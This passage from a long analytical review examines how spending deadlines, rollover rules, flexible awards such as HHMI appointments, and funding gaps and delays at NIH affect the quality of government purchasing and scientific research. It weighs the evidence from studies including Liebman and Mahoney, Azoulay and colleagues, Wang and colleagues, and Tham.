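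They dated each project by its first contract and compared those from the last week of a fiscal year with the rest. Projects that scored in the bottom two of five bands accounted for 48.7% of the money in last-week projects, compared with 8.6% of the money in other projects. Last-week spending had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on which differences in year, agency and type of project they controlled for. In a simpler regression, last-week spending scored one point lower out of ten.

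A few very large last-week projects with much worse ratings account for a good deal of this, but the typical last-week project was also somewhat worse. When every project counts equally, regardless of cost, 10.6% of last-week projects were in the bottom two bands, compared with 5.7% of the others, and their odds of a lower rating were about 1.8 times as high.

The gap also comes entirely from the chief information officers' judgement. The cost and schedule scores showed no significant difference, perhaps because managers can reset a target after missing it. An officer might have marked a project down because she remembered the rush in which it began. If so, Liebman and Mahoney reasoned, the gap would be larger where the officer had been at the agency for more than three years, but it was about the same. They also thought the true gap was probably wider, since the website covered only active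 projects. Agencies would already have cancelled some of the worst projects begun late in the year and finished some of the best begun earlier.

They also found signs of haste. In the last week, the share of contract spending that was opened to competitive bidding but drew only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 20%. But agencies may also keep their weakest projects for the end of the year and fund them only if money is left, and the data weren't enough to distinguish this from haste. The difference would matter to a funder because more planning time helps only if the project was rushed, not if the idea was bad.

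### The Justice Department's exemption

Since 1992, the Department of Justice has had permission to move unspent money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund for IT and related projects. It can use this money for up to five years. If expiring budgets cause the rush, the department's IT spending shouldn't have one.

Liebman and Mahoney found that only 3.4% of the department's IT spending fell in the last week, compared with 9.3% of its other spending. Other agencies had the opposite pattern, with 12.1% of IT spending and 8.5% of other spending in the last week. The difference between these two gaps is a reduction of 9.5 percentage points, which they attribute to rollover. This is good evidence, but it comes from one department. The exemption began 12 years before the contract data, so nobody can use those data to check whether the department's IT spending jumped in the last week before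 the exemption, as it did at other agencies.

The evidence on quality is very limited. Of the department's 15 projects on the IT Dashboard, only one started in the last week of a fiscal year. That project scored 8.3, the highest of the 15, and the other 14 averaged 6.7. Liebman and Mahoney report that the effect is statistically significant, but they warn against relying on a single project.

Rollover can work only if the funder lets recipients keep their savings. If Congress cut an agency's next budget by a dollar for every dollar it saved, the agency would have no reason to save. Letting recipients keep only part of their savings may not be enough. If the research team in the example could carry over only half of its unspent money, each dollar it saved would be worth 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to it, the same as a dollar spent in the rush. The Justice Department rolled over $1.8 billion between 1994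 and 2006 and drew the kind of criticism that agencies fear. In 2008, Senator Tom Coburn complained that it was keeping money it didn't need instead of returning it to taxpayers.

To estimate what rollover would be worth more widely, Liebman and Mahoney extended their model to monthly spending over many years and set it to reproduce the jump in spending and the fall in ratings. In this version, Congress could allow full rollover, cut an agency's budget by 13% and get the same value as before. Limited changes would bring much of the gain:

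| Change to the rules | Share of the gain from full rollover |
|---|---|
| One-month grace period | 41% |
| Two-month grace period | 66% |
| Four-month grace period | 90% |
| Two-year budgets | 70% |
| Three-year budgets | 90% |

A grace period reduces the rush rather than just delaying it, because by the time it ends the agency has its next budget to use as a reserve. The exact figures are less certain than the ranking. NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014) summarises an earlier version of the paper, which reached 90% with a three-month grace period. The model also assumes that agencies never procrastinate and aren't already setting money aside in contracts they can change later.

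### A second look at the ratings

Fichtner and Albanese returned to the IT Dashboard with data from fiscal years 2014 to 2017 and found no drop in quality in projects started at year-end. The result went against their expectations, as they wrote for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre that had criticised year-end spending. Chief information officers rated projects that began in the last month of the fiscal year 4.11 out of 5 on average, slightly above the 3.90 for other projects. Starting late in the year had almost no correlation with delays or cost overruns. In contracts at the Departments of Energy and State, it also had almost no correlation with whether firms had competed for the work.

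This doesn't refute the earlier finding. Fichtner and Albanese had only 208 IT projects, 57 of them late, and they calculated simple correlations without allowing for differences between agencies or types of project. They also looked at the whole last month, in which several ordinary weeks can obscure a bad one. Liebman and Mahoney had found that last-month projects were only moderately worse than the rest. Fichtner and Albanese suggested that later studies look at the final days or weeks.

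One of their warnings applies to both studies, though. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 25 IT programmes and concluded that the chief information officers' ratings had understated the risk in 19 of them. Random mistakes in the ratings would make a gap harder to find but wouldn't create one. If the officers' bias varied with the time of year, however, Liebman and Mahoney's main result on quality would be in doubt, because it depends on those ratings.

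*End-of-Year Spending and the Long-Run Employment Effects of Training Programs* (Fitzenberger, Furdas and Sajons, 2016), a German study, avoids the problem by looking at whether spending helped people find work. It uses budget rules of the 1980s and early 1990s that led to extra training for unemployed people at the end of the year. People who got a place only for budgetary reasons didn't benefit, though participants as a whole gained modestly in the long run. This is probably the most direct evidence that money spent to beat a deadline does less good. Eichenauer criticised an earlier version for not discussing how far the result would apply elsewhere, given that the extra places existed whether or not anyone suitable needed them.

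### Procrastination and poor planning

The other dispute is about why agencies hold money back. Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, argues that officials procrastinate because finding and arranging a good purchase takes effort. They then hurry at the end of the year because their managers judge them partly on whether they have used their budgets.

Baumann's working paper puts capital spending in the last month of the financial year at 1.91 times the monthly average for the UK and 3.06 times for Northern Ireland. His main evidence against the precautionary model is that this jump remained after the UK began letting departments carry money forward in 1998–99. If departments had been saving as a precaution, it should have shrunk. Among Northern Ireland's departments, he found the largest jumps where needs were most predictable, the reverse of what the model implies. He also calculated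 that the model can produce jumps this large only if departments' needs are many times harder to predict than inflation or unemployment.

Liebman and Mahoney had considered a different form of procrastination, in which the offices that leave things late are also the ones that buy badly. When they compared projects from the same office, the late ones still had lower ratings, by about as much as before. They could identify the office for only 41% of projects, and the test doesn't rule out Baumann's explanation, in which competent officials put things off too.

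Carryover seems to have stopped the rush at the Justice Department but not in the UK. UK departments may have doubted that the Treasury would let them keep their savings, in which case Liebman and Mahoney's model predicts little change. Or the separate fund at Justice may keep its officials from looking as if they have underspent. There isn't much evidence for either explanation.

A funder would want to know which explanation fits its own grantees. If a team is holding money back in case something urgent comes up, carryover lets it replace work worth 0.6 per dollar with work worth 1.2. If the team is putting off decisions, carryover may only move the rush to the following year, and an earlier deadline might do more good. Baumann proposes a charge on spending, with a rate that rises during the year. With a 20% charge in the second half, a department with £120 could buy £120 of goods before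 the halfway point but only £100 after it. In his model, such a charge raises the value of spending by more than 10%. But it would penalise a team that had a good reason to wait.

Eichenauer offers a third explanation, that some bureaucracies plan badly. She studied payments by 27 rich countries into World Bank funds from 2002 to 2013. These countries' fiscal years end in March, June, September or December, so she could separate the effect of an expiring budget from that of the season. On average, a country paid in about $87 million in the last quarter of its fiscal year, compared with $61 million in an average quarter. This year-end increase was smaller in countries with more effective bureaucracies. Her tests of the other two explanations were inconclusive. She doesn't claim to have proved that good administration causes smaller increases, since richer or more open countries could differ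 in other ways.

Her data also include late payments that may do no harm. Many of the World Bank funds can hold money for years, so a donor can pay on the last day of its budget without anyone rushing a project. A foundation that must pay out money by December could do the same by giving a research group a grant with a distant end date.

Sellers may add to the rush. Baumann and Klymak (2022) found that UK embassies in every country spent more at the end of the UK fiscal year, and also when local firms' fiscal years ended. A salesperson with an annual target may offer a discount to meet it before the year ends.

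### From purchasing to research

Salaries make up most of the cost of research, and payrolls don't rise sharply in the last week. Liebman and Mahoney left out the pay of federal employees, about 13% of federal spending, because a new employee must also be paid the following year. In the $300,000 grant described earlier, only the $75,000 for computing and a workshop, a quarter of the budget, would be easy to spend quickly.

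The group can still end up rushing to spend money it budgeted for salaries. Suppose it fills a $120,000-a-year post four months late. It has $40,000 left over that it can no longer spend on that salary. If the grant lets it move money between budget lines, it may buy $40,000 of computing that it doesn't much need. If the grant forbids this, the money goes back to the funder. A strict earmark can therefore prevent rushed spending before the deadline, but it also stops the group from buying computing that it does need.

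Research and development is the closest category to research in the contract data, and 5.3% of its spending fell in the last week of the year, compared with 8.7% for all contracts. That is still nearly three times an even share. Nobody rated the quality of these contracts, and they are a poor match for a grant to a research group. An agency only has to sign a contract by 30 September, and the contractor can do much of the work afterwards, so the agency may rush its choice of project without rushing the research. Science agencies face the same pressure to commit money when they award grants, but a researcher near the end of a grant has to finish spending it.

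Many US federal grantees have some of the flexibility that Liebman and Mahoney recommend for agencies. The default extension for unfinished research can be three times as long as the grace period that brought 90% of the gain in their model. Their percentages may not apply to research, though, because they describe agencies that get a new budget every year. A research group often has no next grant to use as a reserve, and its staff may start looking for other jobs months before the money runs out.

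## Comparisons of flexible and project-bound science funding

Comparing scientists who have flexible money with scientists who don't is a more direct way to learn what it does for research. The best-known comparison, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), follows biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder in the US, had appointed as investigators, and similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants. Manso's model implies that the HHMI investigators should explore more, because they are less likely to lose their funding after an early failure.

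### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

NIH's standard project grant, the R01, funds research described in a detailed proposal. Azoulay and colleagues describe NIH's terms as short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal. HHMI instead selects individual scientists, who apply with a CV and a research summary of about 3,000 words, less than a fifth of the length of a sample R01 application, according to the blog Nintil. The scientists it selects have great freedom over what they work on.

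HHMI investigators also have much more time than R01 grantees. Nintil puts the formal HHMI term at seven years, but HHMI renews more than 80% of appointments, and the median investigator keeps the support for 16 years. An R01, by comparison, has roughly a 30% chance of renewal at first. HHMI's first review is lenient, and an investigator who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding to wind down.

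The two groups overlap. Researchers often apply for an R01 after doing part of the proposed work, and they spend some of the money on other things. HHMI pays an investigator's salary, some research costs and special equipment, but not the wages of extra laboratory staff, so many investigators also hold R01s. The study therefore compares scientists who have a large flexible award, often alongside project grants, with scientists who rely mainly on project grants.

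The study compared 73 HHMI scientists, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. According to MIT News, an earlier version had a second comparison group of 92 scientists with NIH's MERIT awards for highly promising projects.

HHMI doesn't choose investigators at random, so Azoulay and colleagues made two adjustments. First, they estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as age, gender, earlier NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers on which the scientist was last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. They then gave more weight to prize winners with a higher estimated chance. Second, they compared how much each group changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if HHMI investigators went from two to four highly cited papers a year and the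 weighted prize winners went from 1.5 to 2.5, the estimated effect of HHMI would be one extra paper a year. This estimate is right only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the HHMI appointments.

By these estimates, appointment as an HHMI investigator raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also began using newer keywords to describe their work, and a wider range of journals cited it. They also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

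If scientists publish 39% more papers and 35% more flops, the share of their papers that flop hardly changes. The figures therefore don't show that a typical HHMI paper was riskier, though Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign of risk-taking, which would fit Manso's theory. The figures fit a group that publishes more papers of every kind and is especially good at producing hits.

The 96% estimate also depends on the method. A simpler difference-in-differences estimate is 43%, and Nintil reports that Azoulay and colleagues consider the larger estimate more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments. The evidence on new topics is weaker still. The difference in the age of keywords was about 0.027 years, or ten days, and was not statistically significant in the simpler estimate.

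### Whether HHMI picked the winners or made them

Before their appointments, the HHMI investigators already had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the unweighted prize winners. By the end of their careers, the ratio was 2.65. Career totals include the earlier papers, so the second ratio understates any change after appointment, but much of the gap existed before HHMI funded them.

The weighting can remove only differences that appear in the data. HHMI's panel interviews candidates and may notice qualities that a publication record doesn't show. Nintil points out that the model of who gets appointed explains only 16% of the variation, and doubts that the rest is chance.

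Luck also complicates the comparison, because the weighting favours prize winners whose records resemble an HHMI investigator's, and some will have those records because of a few lucky years. Nintil compares this with choosing fund managers by their recent returns, where the lucky ones later fall back to average while the skilled ones keep doing well. If HHMI's panel can tell lucky scientists from skilled ones, its investigators will pull ahead even if the award does nothing. The prize winners' output of top papers did fall after the comparison began, and the study doesn't explain why.

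Azoulay and colleagues anticipated some of this. The two groups had worked on similarly novel topics before the appointments, and the prize panels often included people similar to those on HHMI's panel, so HHMI was unlikely to be much better at spotting explorers. Talent alone would not obviously lead to more flops. Scientists also couldn't apply to HHMI themselves at the time; universities had to nominate them. Nintil replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have nominated explorers anyway.

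The award probably helped, since even the lower estimate is large and some of the defences are reasonable, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the often-repeated 96% suggests. The result also comes from a very small group of elite scientists, and Azoulay has said it is unclear how well the model would scale.

### Purpose, time and money together

HHMI gave its investigators freedom of purpose, a longer commitment, lenient reviews, prestige and about $1 million a year, all at once. Even if the two groups were perfectly matched, the study couldn't show what a seven-year grant for a fixed project would do, or a one-year grant with no fixed purpose. If Manso's model is right, much of the benefit could come from the long commitment, which a funder can also offer in an earmarked grant.

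The extra money is hard to measure too, because some of it replaced other grants. The investigators had 1.35 times as much NIH funding as the prize winners before appointment but only 0.82 times as much by the end of their careers. HHMI may also have steered their research more than its terms imply. Nintil reports a second-hand story of an investigator who quit because HHMI wanted him to use newer and fancier tools than he thought he needed.

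Larger datasets don't solve the problem of separating the effect of flexibility from other differences between grants. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?*, looked at quality scores for 113,877 UK journal articles and found that funded research tended to score higher in every field. They list nine ways grants differ, including how specific the goal is, how long the money lasts, which costs it covers and whether anyone evaluates the work afterwards. They considered it impossible in practice to separate the effects of these differences in a study of all research funding.

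Comparing NIH's Pioneer Award with its R01 grants comes somewhat closer to separating the effect of flexibility from the effect of duration. Like HHMI, the Pioneer Award funds a scientist based on a CV and a broad plan, but it lasts up to five years, about as long as a typical R01 does now. The grants still differ in size, since the Pioneer Award provides about $700,000 a year, roughly twice the average R01.

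Nintil summarises an evaluation of 35 Pioneer Award winners from 2004 to 2006. The evaluators compared them with four groups: R01 holders with similar records, randomly chosen R01 holders, HHMI investigators, and finalists who had narrowly missed the award. They also asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation. Overall, Nintil ranks the Pioneers about level with the HHMI investigators, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the random R01 holders. In the expert ratings, a matched R01 holder near the top of that group scored about the same as a Pioneer near the bottom of theirs.

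The finalists are the most useful comparison because the same panel nearly chose them. But they started with slightly fewer citations than the winners and may have proposed less risky work, so selection could again explain part of the gap.

The Pioneer Award looks worse per dollar than R01 grants. The Pioneers produced fewer than 300 papers, and the same money spent on random R01s would have produced about twice as many. The Pioneers also had fewer total citations than most sets of random R01s with the same cost. Their most-cited papers did better than those of the random R01 holders, but Nintil had no per-dollar figures for this. The award could still suit a funder that cares mainly about rare breakthroughs, but probably not one that wants a steady supply of useful results.

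An earlier NIH report describes what Pioneers did with their freedom. Of the 21 who answered, seven had changed their planned research, and six thought their project had failed. Of the applicants who didn't win, 80% still carried out at least part of the proposed research, and 24% carried out all of it, using other grants or working without funding. So either their existing grants were flexible enough to allow the work, or their proposals were conventional enough to attract ordinary funding. NIH's reviewers turned down some good proposals because they could attract ordinary funding, and the award was for work that nobody else would fund.

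Some scientists have funding that isn't tied to a project and has no end date. The roughly 1,200 principal investigators on NIH's own staff, who receive a tenth of its budget, don't apply for grants. Azoulay and Li wrote in 2020, according to Nintil, that they knew of no evidence comparing this arrangement with outside grants. Such a comparison would have to account for differences other than funding. Critics who said that the quality of NIH's internal research had declined blamed rigid pay and promotion rules that made it hard to keep the best people.

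### Block funding and competitive grants in Japan

Awards to researchers rather than projects can concentrate money on those who already have high status. Canada's health research agency spent about $100 million of its $600 million annual budget on seven-year Foundation Grants, then decided to end them because of inequities by gender, research area and institution. Nintil could find no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

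Wang, Lee and Walsh, in *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), tested how status matters in Japan, where professors have long had both block funding from their universities and competitive grants. The block funding goes to a "chair", a full professor with a few junior colleagues, and was estimated in 2003 at about $25,000 a year. Its holders don't need a review panel to approve their projects, whereas a competitive grant pays for a proposal that reviewers have approved.

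Wang and colleagues surveyed scientists about the projects behind particular papers from 2001 to 2006, asking what share of the money came from each source. They received 2,081 responses (a 27% response rate) and used 1,399. They called a project competitively funded if at least 25% of its money came from outside the institution, as about three quarters were. This definition is loose because outside money includes donations and payments from companies, but the main results were similar when they excluded private donations.

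Wang and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of sources was. Suppose journal A accounts for 1% of all citations in a year and journal B for 2%. If papers cited journals at random, about 0.02% of pairs would be A followed by B. If the real figure is 0.002%, the pair is ten times rarer than expected by chance. They calculated this ratio for every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and based the paper's score on its rarer pairs. The measure can detect a biologist who borrows from computer science, but it can miss a radical idea in a paper with an ordinary reference list.

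Wang and colleagues found that competitively funded projects produced more novel research on average than block-funded ones, the opposite of what they expected, but the result varied with the status of the scientist who answered the survey. The table gives the difference in novelty between the two kinds of project, on a scale with a standard deviation (the typical spread between papers) of about 2.1. The last column uses the exact share of outside money instead of the 25% cut-off.

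| Scientists | At least 25% outside money, compared with less | All outside money, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.35 | +0.54 |
| Associate and full professors | +0.60 | +0.72 |
| Assistant professors | −0.34 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Women | −0.55 | −0.39 |
| Seven leading universities | +0.89 | +0.97 |
| Other universities | +0.25 | +0.43 |

The gaps by rank and gender are statistically significant with the 25% cut-off but only marginally so with the exact share. The gap between universities is not significant with either measure. For assistant professors, the second column shows almost no difference between the two kinds of funding, so the claim that competitive grants make junior researchers' work less novel depends partly on where the cut-off falls. The result for women is also uncertain, because women led only 5% of the papers.

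Competitive grants could produce this pattern in two ways. Reviewers could choose different ideas depending on who proposes them, or the grant could change how recipients work. Only the second is an effect of the earmark. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues split the projects into those that had gone largely as planned and those that had changed. They reasoned that a grant can't have altered a project that followed its original plan, so any difference in novelty among those projects must come from selection.

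The disadvantage for junior researchers was much larger among the projects that had changed. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the grants themselves made junior researchers more cautious, perhaps because they worried about delivering what they had promised or lacked experience with the paperwork. For senior researchers, the advantage of competitive grants seemed to come from selecting better ideas.

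But an earmark that works will often keep a project on its original plan. A junior researcher who had a better idea halfway through and dropped it to satisfy the funder would count in this test as unaffected by the grant. Wang and colleagues concede that their method rests on "perhaps heroic" assumptions. Still, about 37% of projects in the survey had changed at least moderately from their original plan, even though most of them had outside money.

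European evidence points the other way for younger scientists. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises a study of the European Research Council by Veugelers and colleagues. Early-career scientists who won the council's grants went on to do riskier research than unsuccessful applicants, but established scientists showed no such effect. This is compatible with the Japanese result, because the study compares winners with applicants who didn't get the grant, and a young scientist with no grant may have very little room to take risks. The council was also less likely to fund applicants with a history of risky research.

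### What a funder gains from seeing a proposal

The Japanese result for senior researchers suggests that one advantage of project grants is in selecting whom to fund. A funder that asks for specific proposals can choose among ideas, even if it later lets the winners work on something else.

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers choose well. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Li and Agha in which NIH projects with higher review scores produced more highly cited papers and more patents. They also cite Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers gave lower ratings to more novel proposals. Both findings can be true if reviewers are good at recognising solid work but bad at judging unfamiliar work.

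In a partial test between 2013 and 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation let a jury choose some proposals and drew others by lottery from those that had passed expert checks. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets of projects did equally well on standard measures such as publications and patent applications. The scheme also gave more grants to women and early-career researchers. Once the checks had removed weak or ineligible proposals, the jury's choices apparently made little difference on these measures.

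A lottery could also settle much of the argument about HHMI. A funder could choose its winners as usual, then draw lots to decide which get a fixed project and which can change course, with the same money and end date for both groups. Nintil calls for funders to build this kind of randomisation into their programmes. Parr and colleagues also want funders to test grant terms, but they still cite comparisons between HHMI and NIH investigators as evidence for the benefits of long, flexible awards.

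### Paying scientists to change topic

Funders also use earmarks to get scientists to work on something they wouldn't have chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied NIH's calls for research on particular topics and found that it takes substantial money to move scientists even slightly away from their usual work. But the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost.

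When changing topics is difficult, a small earmark may not redirect an established researcher. The researcher may instead describe existing work in the funder's terms, or let someone who already works on the topic take the money. The funder would then nominally get the research it asked for, but the field's work would change little.

Larger sums can shift a whole group's agenda. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of German science and engineering groups in 2000, which found that groups that got a large share of their funding from big companies also took research ideas from those companies, while groups with mainly public money tended to get their ideas from within science. Companies may simply have funded groups that already shared their interests, so the study doesn't show how much the money changed the groups' agendas.

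Wang and colleagues mention Goldfarb's argument that high-ability researchers can draw on several funders and so divert effort from what any one of them wants, while weaker researchers have to follow the funding agency's interests more closely. This applies the rule for binding earmarks to individuals, and it might help explain why competitive grants seem to constrain junior researchers more than senior ones.

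### Changing or stopping a project midway

A funder can also keep project grants but revise the projects while they are under way. At ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy technology, managers can rewrite a project's plan or stop the project midway. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied this practice in *Know When to Fold 'Em*. It lets a project adapt to new results, as unrestricted money would, but gives the manager much more say in what changes.

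A funder that stops weak projects early can start more projects. Suppose it has $3 million for projects that cost $300,000 each, half of which succeed. If it pays for ten in full, it can expect five successes. If it can recognise the failures halfway and stop them, the average project costs $225,000, so the same money starts about 13 projects and yields between six and seven successes. The gain disappears if a third of the projects that would have succeeded look like failures at the halfway point, because the funder will stop those too.

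Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) that recommends starting many projects and dropping those that don't show early promise, in order to get the most breakthroughs. Nintil objects that the model assumes funding policy doesn't affect which projects scientists propose. Scientists choose what to propose partly by what they expect a funder to tolerate, so if they know the funder cuts projects early, they may never propose the ones that take years to show results.

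Active management therefore loosens the restriction on what the money can be used for but makes the money less secure. It suits work with clear intermediate results, such as whether a battery holds its charge. Even there, Parr and colleagues warn that milestones can make it harder to adapt when research produces unexpected results, so managers need to be willing to change milestones as well as enforce them.

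### The studies side by side

| Study | Contrast | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | HHMI investigators and NIH-funded prize winners | 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations, or 43% by a simpler method | HHMI may have chosen better scientists, and several terms differed at once |
| Pioneer Award evaluation, in Nintil | Pioneers, finalists, HHMI investigators and R01 holders | Higher expert ratings than R01 holders, but fewer papers per dollar | Winners were stronger than finalists beforehand and had larger grants than R01 holders |
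| Wang and colleagues | Competitive and block funding in Japan | More novelty with competitive funding overall, but not for junior researchers or women | Peer review and project restrictions come together |
| Veugelers and colleagues, in Ke and colleagues | European Research Council winners and unsuccessful applicants | More risk-taking by early-career winners only | Compares a grant with no grant, not two sets of terms |
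| Volkswagen Foundation, in Parr and colleagues | Projects chosen by jury and by lottery | No difference in publications or patent applications | Tests how to choose projects, not how much freedom to give them |
| Myers | NIH calls for research on particular topics | Even a small change of topic takes substantial funding | Covers the choice of topic before a grant, not changes during one |

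## What happens to research when grants lapse, are rushed or are handed back

A scientist on a good grant can still run out of money before the next one starts. The best evidence on what happens then comes from NIH's R01 grants, which usually last four or five years before they need renewal. Most scientists apply a year or two early, but even a successful renewal can start late. NIH often begins its fiscal year without a final budget from Congress, and it has three rounds of applications a year, so it may hold back money in the autumn in case better projects turn up in the spring. This is the precautionary saving that Liebman and Mahoney describe, but here it makes labs wait for their money.

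### Gaps between grants

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used payment records from 31 US universities to compare labs whose R01 renewals came more than 30 days late with labs whose renewals came sooner. All the labs eventually got their renewals. A little over 20% of renewals were late, some by more than 300 days.

The typical lab with only one R01 paid four people from its NIH grants and spent about $17,000 a month, mostly on wages. When the renewal was late, spending fell as low as 96% below that of labs with prompt renewals, and took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up. From three months before expiry to a year after, labs with late renewals spent 52% less in total. In the month after expiry, they paid 87% fewer people.

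These figures probably overstate how much the late labs cut back. The two groups began to diverge three months before expiry, when labs that expected a prompt renewal could already spend some of the new grant under the 90-day rule. The records also leave out universities' own money. A university administrator told Tham that this money was easier to get for essentials such as live animals than for staff. Graduate students might be able to teach during a gap, but postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) would have to find other jobs.

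Labs with more than one R01 kept their total spending steady through a late renewal, though they paid 22% fewer people in the month after expiry. Each grant had a stated purpose, but the restrictions were apparently loose enough for money from one grant to cover a gap in another. A lab with a single grant could get the same protection from unrestricted savings.

In a larger sample of over 22,000 renewals, Tham found no effect on the number of papers that labs published or on their citations. Scientists may have used the gap to write up old results, or their universities may have covered the most urgent costs. Papers appear at irregular intervals, sometimes years after the work, which makes the effect of a short interruption hard to detect. Tham considers the estimates too imprecise to settle the question. The estimates also cover only papers by the scientist who runs the lab, so they would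 miss any loss of later work by former postdocs.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) tracked lab staff by linking university payments to US earnings and tax records. In labs with a single R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the US by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the people who stopped working in the US because of a gap seem to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for postdocs and graduate students.

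The fall in publishing suggests that most of those who left gave up research rather than continuing it abroad, and so were a loss to science as a whole and not only to the US. Staff who kept working in the US earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued, with the largest drops among trainees and other non-faculty staff. Most people in a lab whose funding was interrupted stayed employed, so the damage is concentrated in a small number of careers.

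A funding gap can cost a lab more working time than the gap itself lasts. Suppose a renewal arrives two months late and the lab's only postdoc leaves when the pay stops. Once the money arrives, the lab needs four months to hire a replacement, who works at half speed for the first six months while learning the methods. The lab has lost nine months of a postdoc's work (2 + 4 + 3), even though it received the full grant. If a postdoc costs $6,000 a month, a $12,000 bridging payment would have prevented the whole loss, as long as the postdoc knew about it early enough to stay.

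Staff have to decide whether to look for another job before they know how long the funding gap will last or whether the grant will be renewed. The uncertainty also affects labs that never have a gap. In a newspaper interview that Tham quotes, the prominent cancer researcher David Cheresh said that uncertainty about NIH funding affected his willingness to hire.

Funders can prevent some funding gaps. When the federal government shut down twice in fiscal year 1996, the National Cancer Institute renewed more than 40% of its R01 grants late, while the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases renewed just over 10% late. Both institutes are part of NIH and faced the same shutdowns, though they may have differed in other ways. The infectious disease institute says it makes a point of issuing awards from the temporary budgets that Congress passes.

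### The stimulus grants of 2009

In February 2009, Congress gave NIH an extra $10.4 billion to spend within two years, as part of a law to stimulate the economy during the recession. NIH's usual budget was $25–30 billion a year. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Researchers Tap into a New Source of Government Dollars*, recipients had to report every quarter instead of every year, and the government could take money back if they were spending it too slowly.

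NIH used some of the windfall to fund proposals that reviewers had rated well but that had just missed the funding cutoff. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared 2,790 of these projects with 9,866 that NIH had funded from its regular budget under the same calls for proposals. The applicants didn't know the stimulus money was coming when they wrote their proposals, so they couldn't have tailored them to it.

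| Measure | Stimulus projects compared with regular ones |
|---|---|
| Citations of the project's most-cited paper | 9.9% fewer |
| The same, per dollar of funding | 13.8% fewer |
| Chance of a paper in the most-cited 5% | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Chance of publishing nothing | No clear difference |

Citations also varied more among the regular projects. The windfall therefore seems to have funded research that was a little less influential and less likely to produce a hit, but no more likely to fail completely. This drop in quality is much smaller than the one Liebman and Mahoney found in last-week IT projects.

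NIH used the stimulus money to fund proposals ranked lower than those it normally funded, and the money also had a short deadline. To separate the two effects cleanly, NIH would have had to give some top-ranked proposals the short deadline or some lower-ranked ones a normal term. The stimulus projects also started later in the year, but this doesn't explain the gap in citations. Among projects that began between May and September 2009, Park and colleagues still found a difference of 14–19%.

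They then allowed for other differences between projects, including the size of the grant and the team, the scientists' earlier funding, and whether the project ended within two years. The gap almost disappeared. In this analysis, projects with less time to produce results published fewer papers, but those papers had about as much impact as papers from longer projects. This would be consistent with the deadline reducing how much a lab publishes and the lower bar reducing the quality of the work.

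But Park and colleagues measured team size by counting the authors on a project's papers. A project that publishes more will tend to have more authors, so adjusting for team size removes some of the difference the analysis is meant to explain. The disappearance of the gap is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

Comparing types of grant may be more useful. The gaps in citations and papers came mainly from R01s, and Park and colleagues suggest that reviewers are better at ranking R01s than small exploratory projects. The stimulus deadline could also explain this, because it cut an R01 to about half its normal length but would hardly have affected NIH's pilot and exploratory grants, which normally last two years or less. But the gap in the chance of a top paper was similar for every type of grant, as we would expect if the bar for funding was lower. The lower bar and the deadline probably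 both mattered, but nobody can say how much each one did.

The loss may also be smaller than these averages suggest. At NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, stimulus R01s had shorter terms and smaller budgets than regular ones but received about as many citations per million dollars. The regular group also includes NIH's best proposals. Park and colleagues would have preferred to compare projects just above and just below the original cutoff, but NIH doesn't publish the scores. They also cite earlier studies in which scientists who narrowly missed a grant published about as much as those who narrowly won one, perhaps because they found money elsewhere.

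### NIH's race to commit its budget

In 2009 NIH had more money than it expected. In 2025 and 2026 its budget was close to normal, but it committed the money to grants very late. Any money NIH hasn't committed by 30 September goes back to the US Treasury (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *NIH funding in limbo as OMB misses 30-day deadline*).

NIH stopped reviewing grants from late January to early March 2025, and the Trump administration then cancelled more than 1,800 active grants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that NIH awarded about $8 billion less between February and June than in the same months a year earlier, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump administration illegally axed NIH grants, government watchdog says*. The GAO concluded that the delays and cancellations illegally withheld money that Congress had approved. The health department, which oversees NIH, replied that NIH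 had quickly rescheduled the meetings it missed. The department counted 837 review meetings held or scheduled between late March and the end of June, 186 more than a year earlier.

Delays continued after the reviews resumed. NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026) reports that NIH was about 44 days behind its usual pace in fiscal year 2025 and 42 days behind in early July 2026. Jennifer Troyer, who ran grant operations at NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025, told NPR that awards she had signed were blocked after another round of checks by the health department, OMB or the White House.

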